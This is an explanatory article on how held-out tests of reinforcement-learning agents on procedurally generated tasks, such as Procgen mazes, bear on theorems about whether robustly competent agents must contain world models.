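# Zero-Shot Generalization of Reinforcement-Learning Agents on Procedurally Generated Tasks as Evidence of Robust Competence

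## Agents, tasks and the question a held-out test is meant to answer

Zero-shot generalisation in reinforcement learning is a trained agent's success on tasks it never encountered in training, at the first attempt and without further learning. Researchers usually measure it with a program that can generate very large numbers of tasks. They train the agent on some of these tasks, then score it on others that they held back. The best-known cases are Procgen, a suite of generated video games, and XLand and AdA, two projects by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind.

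Such scores interest engineers, who need to know whether an agent will cope with conditions it wasn't trained for. They also matter to theorists because, according to several theories, we can infer a good deal about an agent's inner workings if it succeeds across a whole class of environments. An experiment can usually test only a sample of that class.

### Reinforcement learning

In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that perceives and acts. Reward is a signal to the agent about the quality of its behaviour, and reinforcement learning is learning to behave more successfully given that signal (ACM, 2025). Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton, who received ACM's Turing Award for laying the foundations of reinforcement learning, began to work out its general framework in the early 1980s. They drew on the theory of Markov decision processes, which assumed that the agent knew how its environment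 worked. Their framework allows the environment and the rewards to be unknown, so the agent has to learn about them by acting.

Suppose, for example, that an agent has to find the exit of a maze on a five-by-five grid. It starts in one corner, and the exit is in one of the other 24 cells. At each step the agent receives an observation, which consists of which sides of its current cell have walls and whether that cell is the exit. It then takes an action by moving up, down, left or right. Reaching the exit earns a reward of 1 and ends the attempt. Nothing else earns a reward, and the attempt also ends after 50 moves. The return is the sum of the rewards over the attempt, so here it is 1 if the agent reaches the exit and 0 if it doesn't.

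The agent's policy is the rule, nowadays usually a neural network, that maps what it has observed so far to its next action. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the cycle in two lines. The agent has an internal state z, and its policy π picks the action:

a_t = π(z_t)

The environment sends back a new observation o, and the agent updates its state:

z_{t+1} = U(z_t, a_t, o_{t+1})

Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over any randomness in the environment and in the agent's choice of actions. In practice, the agent makes many attempts, and a learning algorithm adjusts the network's numerical weights to make actions that tended to lead to reward more likely.

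The internal state matters because the agent sees so little of the maze. Two junctions can have walls on the same sides, and so produce the same observation, even though the way to the exit is left from one and right from the other. Researchers call this partial observability, and an agent facing it generally needs some memory of where it has been.

### Families of tasks and held-out tests

If the agent trains on only one maze, it can earn a perfect return by learning a fixed sequence of moves. That sequence is useless in any other maze, but a test on the same maze would never reveal this. As Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, much of the field tested policies on the same environment they were trained in, with Atari games and simulated robot bodies as the usual benchmarks. These policies did badly on slightly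 altered versions of their environments, and often failed when researchers changed only the random seed that sets the starting conditions.

The remedy is to use many mazes, which procedural generation supplies. A task generator is a program that takes a random number, the seed, and builds a task from it. The same seed always gives the same maze, and a new seed usually gives a new one. Suppose the generator makes only mazes that have no loops and leave no cell cut off. A five-by-five grid has 557,568,000 such layouts, and 24 possible exits for each make over 13 billion tasks. These tasks differ in layout and goal but have the same four moves and the same physics (walls stop you). The generator also determines how often each maze appears. Two generators could both be capable of producing all 13 billion tasks, but one might mostly produce long, winding corridors and the other short, branching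 ones.

Kirk and colleagues describe such a family of tasks with one extra variable, which they call the context. Like the seed, it stays fixed during an attempt and changes between attempts. It may determine the starting state, the rewards, the physics and what the agent observes. Only the set of available actions stays the same across contexts. A generalisation test needs two sets of contexts, one for training and one for testing.

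For the maze, an experimenter might draw 200 seeds for training and another 1,000 for the held-out tasks, checking that no maze is in both sets. The evaluation is zero-shot if the agent's weights are fixed and it has had no practice runs on the held-out mazes or data from them. The policy may still take the whole history of the current attempt as input, so the agent can keep track of which corridors it has already tried.

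Suppose the agent escapes from 198 of the training mazes and 870 of the held-out ones. Its average return is 0.99 in training and 0.87 on the test, and the difference is the generalisation gap:

gap = average training return − average held-out return = 0.99 − 0.87 = 0.12

The gap is easy to misread on its own. An agent that moves at random fails about equally often on both sets, so its gap is close to zero. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend the held-out score as the main measure, with the gap as a supplement.

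The held-out score is an average, so very different agents can score 0.87. One may fail in scattered mazes for no visible reason, while another may fail in every maze whose exit is more than 20 moves away and succeed in all the rest. The score is also evidence about further mazes only if those mazes resemble the tested ones in some relevant way. To get this resemblance, experimenters usually draw training and test tasks from the same generator. Without some assumption of resemblance, little can be guaranteed. Kirk and colleagues note that one can easily design families of tasks in which no agent could generalise to new members without strong prior knowledge of them.

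### The agent-like structure problem

How an agent succeeds is a separate question from how well it performs. An agent that escapes from maze after maze might build a map in memory as it moves, search the map for a route to unexplored cells, and check each possible route against a stored goal, "be at the exit". Many people picture a purposeful system this way, with a world model, a planner and a representation of its goal. Does reliable success across many environments mean that an agent must have something like these components?

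Researchers in agent foundations, a field that studies in the abstract what an agent is, call this the agent-like structure problem, or the agent structure problem. Scott Garrabrant posed the question in a short post in August 2019, and versions by John Wentworth and Alex Altair followed in September 2022 and April 2024, according to the dates in LessWrong's index of posts on the subject, *Agent-Structure Problem*. Nobody has yet formulated it as a single mathematical statement. *Agent structure problem*, a wiki entry by Dovetail, a research group that works on it, calls it a "pre-formal conjecture" that a system with agent-like behaviour probably has agent-like structure.

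*Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (Wentworth, 2022) starts from a formulation by Thomas Kwa, who had offered $5,000 for a precise statement with a proof or disproof. The premise is that a system steers distant parts of the world into a small portion of their possible states. The hoped-for conclusion is that the system very probably contains a world model and a search process, with the probability approaching 1 as the system grows larger or optimises harder. Wentworth defines a search process as one that takes in a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that achieves it, without necessarily trying every possible action. A world model takes in observations and answers queries from the search process. Each must be a module that exchanges information with the rest of the system only through those inputs and outputs. Altair's version adds a third component, a representation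 of the system's values, which determines which predicted outcomes the system prefers.

The claim is about what is physically or computationally inside a system, so Wentworth gives no credit for showing that the system merely behaves *as if* it had these parts. Wentworth would also reject a solution that works only for environments with no hidden state. Such a solution would exclude even the little maze above, where most of the layout is out of sight.

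Wentworth later amended Kwa's premise to say that the system must steer the world *robustly*. An exchange in the comments on the post shows why the word is needed. One commenter imagined a computer program that waits a day and then takes over many machines through an undiscovered security flaw. From outside, the program seems to have formidable control over distant parts of the world, but it has no model of anything and plans nothing. The reply was that it works only until somebody patches the flaw, whereas a system with a world model and a planner could look for another. Robustness therefore means continued success when circumstances change, so defining it requires an environment class that specifies which circumstances count.

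There are doubts about whether the conjecture is true. The same commenter sketched an agent that improves its plan in small steps, each time against a fresh batch of candidate world models weighted by how well they fit the data. It would eventually reach the same plan as an agent with separate modules, but would never store anything identifiable as its model of the world. An older doubt comes from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour doesn't need internal representations. Richens and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, concede that the success of agents trained without explicit models has largely borne Brooks out, but prove that an agent able to achieve complex enough goals must have learned a model that can be extracted from its policy. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World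 Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends that result to partly hidden environments and randomised agents. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves that an agent with low average regret, meaning a small average shortfall from the best possible performance, must have predictive internal state. The theorems make different assumptions about how widely and how well the agent succeeds.

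Either answer would be useful for AI safety. Dovetail argues that if the conjecture is broadly right, an observer could bound how agentic a system is by watching it from outside. If it is wrong, systems can perform reliably across a wide range of environments without being agents internally. Those would be good systems to build if agents are the more dangerous kind of AI.

### The left wall and the look-up table

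Altair gives a simple example of how success can mislead. If the environment class consists of mazes without loops, and performance is measured by whether the system ever reaches the end, then the rule "stay against the left wall" always works, even though there is nothing agent-like about it.

Each loop-free five-by-five maze has 25 cells joined by 24 passages. An agent that follows the left wall goes down each passage at most once in each direction, so it visits every cell, including the exit, within 48 moves, which is under the limit of 50. It therefore earns a return of 1 on all 13 billion tasks, with a generalisation gap of zero. The agent has no map, makes no plans and only has to remember which way it is facing. Testing it on more mazes from this generator would never reveal these limitations, because it solves all of them.

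One maze from outside the class is enough to defeat the wall-follower. With no inner walls and the exit in the middle of the room, the wall-follower walks round the edge until time runs out, while an agent that kept a map would soon notice the unexplored cells in the centre. An agent can therefore succeed on every task in a narrow class with a simple trick, even if the class contains billions of tasks. Inferring an agent's structure from its success requires a class diverse enough that such shortcuts fail on some of its tasks.

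The standard counterexample is a cruder policy, a look-up table that lists inputs with an action for each and has one default action for everything else. In the maze, an input would be the history of the attempt so far. A big enough table can match a sophisticated agent move for move on any finite collection of mazes. Harwood (2025), in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, concludes that no finite number of observed inputs and outputs can show that a black box is computing a function rather than reading the answers off a list. The difference becomes visible only on an input missing from the list, and it matters because two systems with identical records can act differently on the next task.

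One way to rule out a lookup table is to compare the system's size with the space a table would need. A program that computes a function stays the same length however many inputs we try it on, but a table needs room for every entry. Harwood works out the least space a table can occupy, even with ideal compression. For a maze agent tested on M different inputs, with the four moves equally common among the right answers, the minimum is M × (log₂ 2M + 3) bits. For a million inputs that is about 24 million bits. A small neural network with a million weights of 32 bits each takes up 32 million bits, so the table would fit. To rule out a table by size alone, the agent would have to answer about 1.3 million different inputs, all correctly. For a network with a billion weights, it would need nearly a billion. Even then, the test would exclude only a pure table. It would leave open every mixture of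 table and calculation, and, as one reader objected to Harwood, almost all real programs are such mixtures.

A table filled in from the 200 training mazes has no entries for what happens further along in a new maze, so it falls back on its default action and mostly walks into walls. A high score on 1,000 held-out mazes is therefore good evidence against that sort of memorising, but it is no evidence against the wall-follower. For any fixed set of test mazes, some larger table would still pass, although nobody could fill it in without knowing the test. *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* (Cross, 2026) avoids this problem by letting the environments grow without limit, so that every finite table eventually runs out of entries. That works in a theorem, but an experimenter has only an average score on a finite number of tasks, all from a generator that somebody wrote. The question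 is whether that score can support a claim about performance "across all environments in the class".

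## What theories of robust competence require of an agent

A robust-competence condition is the formal premise that an agent does well across some class of cases. Any theory that infers an agent's internal workings from its success needs such a condition, which specifies what varies from case to case, what counts as success, and how many cases the claim must hold for. This last part is called the quantifier. Depending on the quantifier, calling the maze agent competent could mean that it escapes from every maze, that it escapes from all but a negligible set, that it does well on average, or that it keeps succeeding as the mazes grow without limit.

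### A template with blanks

Altair's version of the agent-like structure problem separates the ingredients neatly. A policy π runs for t steps in each environment of a class, and a function perf(π, t) condenses the results into one number. Altair then keeps only the policies that fall short of ideal performance by at most δ and whose description is at most n symbols long. The last ingredient, struct(π), scores how agent-like a policy's internals are, from 0 to 1. The hoped-for theorem would supply a function ε such that every surviving policy satisfies

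struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(t, δ, n)

with ε shrinking towards zero as the running time grows and the shortfall falls.

The limit on length rules out look-up tables, whose size grows exponentially with the running time. Even with one-bit observations, a table for 50 steps needs more than 10¹⁵ rows. But n must be large enough to allow at least one real agent, because no ten-line program does well in a rich class of environments.

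Nobody can prove or refute this statement yet, because perf and struct are placeholders. Perf gives one number for a whole class of environments, which could be the worst result or some kind of average. Altair considers expected utility the most natural choice, which is an average and so needs a probability for each environment. The theorems proved so far do define performance, but most of them show only that the policy contains information about its environment, which is a weaker conclusion than agent-like structure.

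### Every goal up to a given depth

*General agents contain world models* sets the strictest condition. It fixes a single environment and varies the goal. The environment must have finitely many states, at least two actions, and unchanging probabilities of moving between states, and the agent must always see which state it is in. The environment must also be communicating, meaning some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. No sequence of moves turns one maze layout into another, so the 13 billion mazes can't be treated as one environment. The theorem can apply only to one maze at a time, and only if the agent can see where it is.

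A basic goal is to reach one of a chosen set of states now, at the next step, or eventually. Goals combine in sequence ("visit the corner, then the centre, then the exit") and as alternatives joined by "or". The goal depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence, so the example in brackets has depth 3. The agent receives the goal as part of its input, and it must satisfy

P(agent achieves ψ) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent achieves ψ)

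for every goal ψ of depth at most n. The failure rate δ is relative. If the best possible agent achieves some goal half the time, δ = 0.1 requires at least 45%. The condition is also unforgiving, because a single achievable goal on which the agent always fails violates it for any δ below 1.

Given such an agent, the theorem shows how to estimate every transition probability in the environment from the policy alone. If P is the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, the error of the estimate is at most

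√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound at depth n = 2 is √(0.5 / 0.9), or about 0.75. This is useless, since guessing 0.5 for every probability would never be off by more than 0.5. At n = 101 the bound is √(0.5 / 90), or about 0.075, and lowering it to 0.01 requires a depth of more than 5,500. Greater depth can also make up for unreliability. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one (δ = 0.9) has the same bound of 0.075 at depth 901.

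In the proof, we offer the agent bets. Suppose one cell of a maze has an icy floor, and moving up from it works with some unknown probability P. We ask the agent either to move left first and then succeed at most k times in ten attempts at the icy step, or to move right first and then succeed more than k times in ten attempts. The first move commits the agent to one of the two branches, so it shows which outcome the policy treats as more likely. If P is 0.7, the probability of more than 6 successes is 65%, and that of more than 7 is only 38%. An optimal agent therefore moves right for every k up to 6 and left from 7 onwards, and the switch at 7 out of 10 reveals the value of P. An agent with δ = 0.1 has to switch at the same point, because choosing the wrong branch on either side of it would lose more than a tenth of the achievable success. Ten attempts make a goal of depth 21, since each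 attempt consists of two sub-goals and the first move adds one. The bound of 0.075 at depth 101 corresponds to 50 attempts.

These bets are the only goals the proof uses. The theorem is stated for all goals, but *General agents contain world models* points out that about n goals for each transition are enough. A maze with 25 cells and four moves has 2,500 combinations of cell, move and next cell, so 50 attempts at each would take about 125,000 goals. This is a tiny part of the full set, whose size grows doubly exponentially with depth. The premise "every goal" is therefore much stronger than necessary, but the necessary goals are very particular, and random draws from the full set would almost certainly never include one.

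The same work contains a theorem about myopic agents, whose goals must all be met at the next step. An agent can be optimal for every such goal and still reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. In a maze with 25 cells, this agent is optimal for over 33 million goals from each starting cell, one for each possible set of target cells. It only has to know which move is most likely to reach the target, not how likely that move is to succeed. Its choices are all compatible with a world in which the moves make no difference and P takes any value. If none of an agent's goals requires several steps, the number it can achieve is therefore a poor guide to what it must know.

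*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes) keeps the "every goal" condition but allows agents to randomise. δ must then be below 0.5, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two branches of a bet always achieves at least half of the best possible success, and would otherwise qualify without having learned anything. Randomising also loosens the bound, which rises from 0.075 to about 0.12 for P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 50 attempts. For agents that don't randomise, the paper also simplifies the bets. The original bets list every order in which the successes and failures could occur, which gives 1,024 sequences for ten attempts. The simpler ones have two alternatives, such as "succeed r times running, or fail s times running", and their error shrinks faster as the depth grows.

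In the extension to partly hidden environments, the goals still refer to the true states, which the agent may not be able to see, so it can achieve a goal without ever finding out. In the proof, the agent makes its opening bet and then wanders at random until it happens to have made enough attempts. This wandering is not penalized, because no goal has a time limit. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for slowness might make the result false. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent in a world where every state looks the same could be optimal without knowing anything about the transitions.

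An agent that is good at only one goal is at the opposite extreme from one that is good at every goal. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculated how much the optimal policy for a single reward function reveals about a fully observed environment. They start by treating all possible transition probabilities as equally likely. With n states and m actions, there are mⁿ policies that pick one action per state. Each is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments, because exchanging the effects of two actions in a state also exchanges those actions in the optimal policy. Learning which policy is optimal therefore narrows down the environment by a factor of mⁿ, or n log₂ m bits. For 25 states and four actions that is 50 bits, while a full description of the environment takes 2,400 independent probabilities.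 The result holds for any reward that isn't the same in every state, however hard or easy it is to earn.

*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) assumes competence at more than one reward but not at every goal. It proves that agents able to carry out a range of intentions expressed in language must have partial world models, which predict well only for the states and actions that matter to those intentions. All of these results concern information that somebody could extract from the policy. They do not show whether the agent uses that information to plan, as *General agents contain world models* acknowledges.

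### Every shift, in almost every environment

A second family of theorems varies the environment and leaves the objective alone. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes one decision on the basis of what it observes. The environment is a network of variables, some of which cause others. A local intervention changes the value of one variable by a rule that ignores all the rest, for instance by setting it to a fixed value or shifting it by a constant. A mixture applies different interventions with different probabilities. For every mixture σ of such interventions, the agent must supply a policy that satisfies

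expected utility under σ ≥ best possible expected utility under σ − δ

Here δ is an absolute amount of utility rather than a proportion.

Suppose a program uses the condition of the pavement each morning to decide whether to recommend that its owner pack an umbrella. It rains on 30% of days, and the pavement is wet on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones. A wet pavement then means a 79% chance of rain, so the program should recommend an umbrella. If the council starts hosing down the street every morning, the pavement will always be wet and the chance of rain will be back to 30%, so the program should not recommend one. It can get this right only if it treats rain as the cause of wet pavements. If wet pavements caused rain, hosing the street would leave the chance at 79%. Records of rain and wet pavements from before the hosing fit both causal directions equally well.

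Mixtures make it possible to work out the probabilities as well as the causal direction. If the council hosed the street on a random fraction of mornings, the right answer on seeing a wet pavement would change when that fraction passed one third. This threshold gives an equation that the probabilities must satisfy, as the switch from right to left did on the icy floor. With enough of these thresholds, Richens and Everitt recover the whole causal network of variables that influence the utility, exactly if the agent is optimal and approximately if it isn't. For small δ, the error grows in proportion to δ, and weak causal links may go undetected. They also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies under these shifts.

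The theorem assumes a policy for each shift, which in the idealised case means that the agent has information about what has changed. The program needs information about the hosing, including how often it happens. The conclusion also holds only for "almost all" environments, meaning that the exceptions have measure zero: if we chose the environment's probabilities at random, the chance of getting an exception would be zero. One type of exception is an environment with a variable that changes how widely the utility varies but never its average, so that no optimal choice depends on it. But people who write environments by hand often use probabilities of exactly 0 and 1, and such environments also form a set of measure zero. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee its conclusion for any particular environment.

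The original theorem also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its utility. This is true of deciding whether to pack an umbrella, since packing one doesn't change the weather. The theorem therefore doesn't cover most of reinforcement learning, where an action such as a step in a maze changes what the agent sees next. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves a version in which actions affect the environment, and applies it to sequences of decisions under partial observability.

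An agent needs more knowledge to succeed under every shift in its environment than to succeed at every goal. *General agents contain world models* gives the example of an environment whose state has two parts, X and Y, where X causes Y at the same moment. An agent can plan perfectly for any goal if it knows how likely each action is to lead to each combined state, and those probabilities are usually the same whether X causes Y or Y causes X. The agent needs to know which causes which only if it has to cope with outside interference in one of them. Tests that vary only the goals therefore support different conclusions from tests that vary how the environment works.

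### Competence on average

No realistic agent succeeds at every goal, and a test score is nearly always an average, so Nayebi drops the worst-case requirement. The goals are again bets on whether a transition will happen at most k times or more than k times in n attempts, but the regret only has to be small on average over all transitions and thresholds k. The regret on each bet is a proportion of the best possible success. Nayebi also allows randomised policies.

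The argument depends on what a wrong bet costs. If one branch has a 51% chance and the other 49%, an agent that always picks the worse one loses only 4% of the achievable success. If the chances are 90% and 10%, it loses 89%. Low average regret therefore forces the agent to be right about lopsided bets and leaves it free to be wrong about close ones. A number γ between 0 and ½ marks the boundary, as the distance from an even chance beyond which a bet counts as lopsided. If the average regret is at most δ̄, the average error of the estimated transition probabilities is at most

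√((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)) / √n + δ̄ (1 + 2γ)/(4γ)

plus a small term of order 1/n. For 50 attempts and δ̄ = 0.1, the best choice of γ gives about 0.39, compared with 0.075 under the "every goal" condition.

As the number of attempts grows, the first term vanishes, but the second can't fall below δ̄, so the gap never fully closes. A better proof wouldn't remove this limit, because an agent might be completely wrong about a tenth of the transitions and perfect on the rest, and no amount of depth would fix that. Under the "every goal" condition, the error goes to zero as depth increases.

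An agent can also have low average regret while knowing nothing about its environment, if most of the transitions in the average are impossible. Consider one maze with 25 cells, where the agent can see which cell it is in and every move has a certain outcome. Of the 2,500 combinations of cell, move and next cell, 100 have a probability of 1 and the other 2,400 have a probability of 0. Suppose an agent always bets "at most k times" and then wanders at random until it has made its attempts. It wins every bet on the 2,400 impossible transitions and loses nearly all of its bets on the other 100, so its average regret is about 0.04. The world model we would extract from it assigns a probability of 0 to every transition, including the 100 that are certain. The model's average error is also 0.04, which is consistent with the theorem.

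Nayebi guards against this in the theorems for partial observability by requiring that a fair share of the bets have a clear "yes" as the right answer and a fair share a clear "no". These bets are about future observations after a fixed series of actions, so the agent doesn't get credit for reaching states it can't see. A bet on whether something will happen only shows whether its probability is above or below 50%. Recovering the probability itself requires the agent to choose between the event and a series of lotteries with known odds.

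One of these theorems concerns memory. If the agent's memory merges the histories that led to two identical-looking junctions, the agent will bet the same way at both and do badly at one of them whenever the right bets differ. Suppose that in a fifth of the test cases, the agent has merged two histories, and the bet is at least 75% likely to succeed after one and at most 25% likely after the other. The agent's average regret is then at least 0.067, so a lower regret would show that fewer than a fifth of the cases involve such merged histories. The guarantee covers only distinctions that the bets test, and Nayebi stresses that an agent need not tell two situations apart if no goal depends on the difference.

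The most ambitious average takes in every environment that a computer could simulate. In Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ with a finite total reward, V is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ. Some weighting is unavoidable. As *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) explains, there are infinitely many environments with no limit on their complexity, so a plain average over them doesn't exist. The chosen weights favour simple environments heavily, and an environment whose program is 20 bits longer counts about a millionth as much.

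A high score does not guarantee competence across this very wide class of environments. Because the weights add up to a finite total, a finite number of environments accounts for almost all of it. An agent could fail in each of the infinitely many others and still score close to the maximum. The measure is also hard to use, since no program can compute K in general, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes it as a theoretical definition unsuited to evaluating real agents directly. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* proposes a practical version that runs the agent in a large sample of simulated environments and combines the results.

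### Success that keeps growing

Cross's theorem for Dovetail applies to an unending sequence of environments, each containing the one before, with a finite list of goals for each. A policy's performance in an environment is the sum of its success probabilities over all starting states and goals. Its robustness is how fast that sum grows as the environments get larger. The theorem sets no requirement for performance on any finite set of tasks.

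Once there are more environments than entries in a look-up table, the table's performance can grow no faster than that of a policy that always takes the table's default action. Suppose that always moving up succeeds in about √T of the first T tasks. A table with the answers to a million tasks then solves at most 1,000,000 + √T of them. Suppose another policy solves one task in a thousand, however many tasks there are. The table stays ahead for the first billion tasks and then falls behind permanently. By this standard the second policy is the robust one, although it would score lower than the table on any test of fewer than a billion tasks.

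Because the comparison ignores constant factors, the theorem is useful only when the share of tasks solved by each fixed action approaches zero as the tasks get larger. If always moving up solved 1% of the tasks at every size, even a perfect policy would solve only 100 times as many, so no policy could outgrow it in the required sense.

Cross models each policy as a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many internal states that reads the goal and the history symbol by symbol and picks an action based on its final state. A policy that outgrows every fixed action must choose each of at least two actions on infinitely many inputs. A finite automaton can only do that by looping through its states, so it must contain at least two loops. Each loop applies the same rule repeatedly to handle infinitely many inputs, which a table can't do. This condition requires much less than a planner or a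 world model. The wall-follower would also meet it, since it solves loop-free mazes of any size.

The table below sets the conditions side by side.

| Condition | What varies | Quantifier | What success is measured against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altair's template | Environments in a class | Left open | Ideal performance, with a limit on the policy's length |
| *General agents contain world models* | Goals up to depth n in one environment | All | A proportion of the best possible success rate |
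| Cifuentes | The same, with randomised agents and hidden states | All | The same, with δ below one half |
| Harwood and colleagues | Nothing: one reward in one environment | Almost all possible environments | The exact optimum |
| Richens and Everitt | Shifts in the environment's causes | All shifts, in almost all environments | The best possible expected utility, minus a fixed amount |
| Nayebi | Bets on transitions or observations | Average | A proportion of the best possible success rate |
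| *Universal Intelligence* | All computable environments | Weighted average | Total reward, with no reference to an optimum |
| Cross's theorem | Ever larger environments and their goals | Asymptotic | The growth achieved by repeating one action |

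## Procgen: training on some levels of a game and testing on others

Procgen is the simplest of the large held-out tests. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues at OpenAI built it because existing benchmarks couldn't show whether an agent had learned a skill or roughly memorised particular sequences of moves (*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, 2020). It consists of 16 small video games, each with a generator that can produce almost unlimited levels. An agent trains on a few hundred levels of one game and then plays other levels from the same generator.

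### The games and the protocol

Many of the games resemble arcade classics. In BigFish, the player eats smaller fish and avoids larger ones until it outgrows them all. In Miner, the player digs through dirt for diamonds while boulders fall around it. In Maze, a mouse looks for cheese, and in Heist, a thief collects coloured keys to open the locks between it and a gem. At each step, the agent receives a 64×64-pixel image and picks one of 15 actions, some of which do nothing in some games.

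The seed determines the level's layout, its graphics, where objects are placed and when enemies appear. The rest is deterministic, so the same actions in the same level always have the same result. In Maze, the seed also determines the maze's size, from 3 × 3 to 25 × 25. The generator uses Kruskal's algorithm, which never creates loops, so the wall-follower could solve every level if it had enough time.

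Each game has an easy and a hard setting. Cobbe and colleagues recommend training on 200 levels for 25 million steps in the easy setting, and on 500 levels for 200 million steps in the hard one. The zero-shot test uses levels drawn from the full distribution. This includes the training levels, but they are a negligible fraction of the total. Some researchers exclude them anyway. The experiments in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), for example, use seeds 0 to 199 for training and seeds from 200 upwards for testing. But a new seed doesn't guarantee a new layout. A 3 × 3 maze has at most 192 layouts without loops, so a test seed may produce a small maze from training in different colours.

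Different games pay out different amounts, so Cobbe and colleagues convert the average return R in each game to a common scale:

normalised return = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

R_min is the score of an agent trained with its view blanked out, and R_max is the highest achievable score or an estimate of it. In easy Maze, the cheese is worth 10 and R_min is 5, so a blind agent finds the cheese in about half of the levels. An agent that solves 80% of the levels has an average return of 8 and a normalised return of 0.6. The benchmark's main score is the mean normalised return over all 16 games.

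This figure describes 16 agents, because researchers train a separate one for each game. Each has only one goal. A level of Heist with three locks involves seven sub-goals in a fixed order (three keys, three locks and the gem), but researchers can't ask the agent to fetch only the blue key. Procgen therefore varies the environment and keeps the goal fixed, as Richens and Everitt's theorem does, although a new seed rearranges a level without changing how the game works. Success on new levels doesn't show which goal the agent has learned. The coin in CoinRun is always at the far right, and some agents have learned to run right instead of going for the coin.

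### How many levels an agent needs

In their main experiment, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents for each game on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and tested them on new ones. They trained each agent for 200 million steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in each update. With small training sets, agents in almost every game did far better on the training levels than on new ones. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. The 500 training levels they recommend are near the point where agents start to generalise at all, which leaves plenty of room for better methods.

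In many games, training scores also rose with the number of levels once the set was large enough. This is odd, because an agent trained on 100 levels gets 2 million steps on each, while an agent trained on 100,000 levels gets only 2,000. In supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples, larger training sets usually lower the training score. Cobbe and colleagues think a varied set of levels acts as a curriculum, so what the agent learns on some levels helps it with others.

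A second experiment imitated the older Atari benchmarks, in which every game runs in the same order. The agent always started on the same first level and advanced only if it succeeded. It rarely got beyond the twentieth level in any game, but in most games it became competent at the first several, and its training curve seemed to show steady progress. When Cobbe and colleagues then put the levels in random order, scores collapsed, and they concluded that the agents had learned almost nothing about the games' levels in general.

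### Why unseen levels are like hidden information

In many of the games, a single frame shows nearly everything that matters. A level of Maze is therefore a fully observed problem, so it has an optimal policy that needs neither memory nor randomness. Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, argue that this no longer holds when the agent has to play levels it hasn't trained on. The training levels are compatible with many possibilities for what the other levels are like, and the agent can't tell which is right. The effect is the same as if part of the state were hidden.

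They call the resulting problem an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP is a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of a task with hidden state, and "epistemic" means that the uncertainty comes from the agent's limited knowledge. Let D be the training data, and let P(M | D) be the probability, given that data, that the agent is facing environment M. The best policy π is the one that maximises

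E_{M ~ P(M | D)} [expected return of π in M]

The agent should behave as if it were in an environment sampled from its own beliefs, without knowing which one.

One of their examples is a guessing game in which the agent has to name what is in a picture. A correct answer ends the game, while a wrong one loses a point and leaves the same picture on the screen. In training, the agent can learn the answer to every picture, so it never needs a second guess. Suppose the training data suggest that a new picture is a shirt with probability 60% and a coat with probability 40%. A policy without memory or randomness guesses "shirt" every time, so in 40% of cases it never finishes. A policy that picks "shirt" 60% of the time and "coat" 40% of the time always finishes eventually, after two guesses on average. A policy that remembers its first answer and switches needs only 1.4 on average. The first policy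 was perfect in training, and its first guess about the new picture is the best the data allow, but it fails because it can't try a different answer when that guess is wrong.

Similarly, in a maze, a policy without memory or randomness that takes a wrong turn at an unfamiliar junction may keep walking into the same dead end until time runs out. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) provides some evidence of this from Miner. A Procgen network assigns a probability to each action, and the agent can either draw an action at random according to those probabilities or always take the most probable one. Keshari's Miner agents scored 5.93 on held-out levels when they drew actions at random. The same agents scored 0.60 when they always took the most probable action, which is below the 1.17 scored by completely random play. Keshari suggests that they were repeating failed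 routes but didn't isolate the cause. In FruitBot, always taking the most probable action worked better.

Ghosh and colleagues designed a method called LEEP on the basis of their argument. It trains several policies on different subsets of the levels and combines them, so that the agent acts more randomly where they disagree. ExpGen, by Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, goes further. It also trains a set of policies, but when they disagree, the agent switches to a separate policy whose only purpose is exploration. Zisselman and colleagues trained all three kinds of agent on 200 levels for 50 million steps. Maze and Heist pay either 10 or nothing, so their scores translate directly into the share of levels solved:

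| Agent | Maze, training levels | Maze, new levels | Heist, training levels | Heist, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 95% | 58% | 80% | 25% |
| LEEP | 98% | 68% | 69% | 44% |
| ExpGen | 97% | 83% | 96% | 69% |

All three agents were nearly perfect on the training mazes, so their different results on new mazes came from how they acted when uncertain. Exploration can lower scores in other games. In BigFish, ExpGen scored 5.95 on the training levels, against 14.24 for PPO, and it needed a stronger base algorithm to match the best methods across the whole benchmark.

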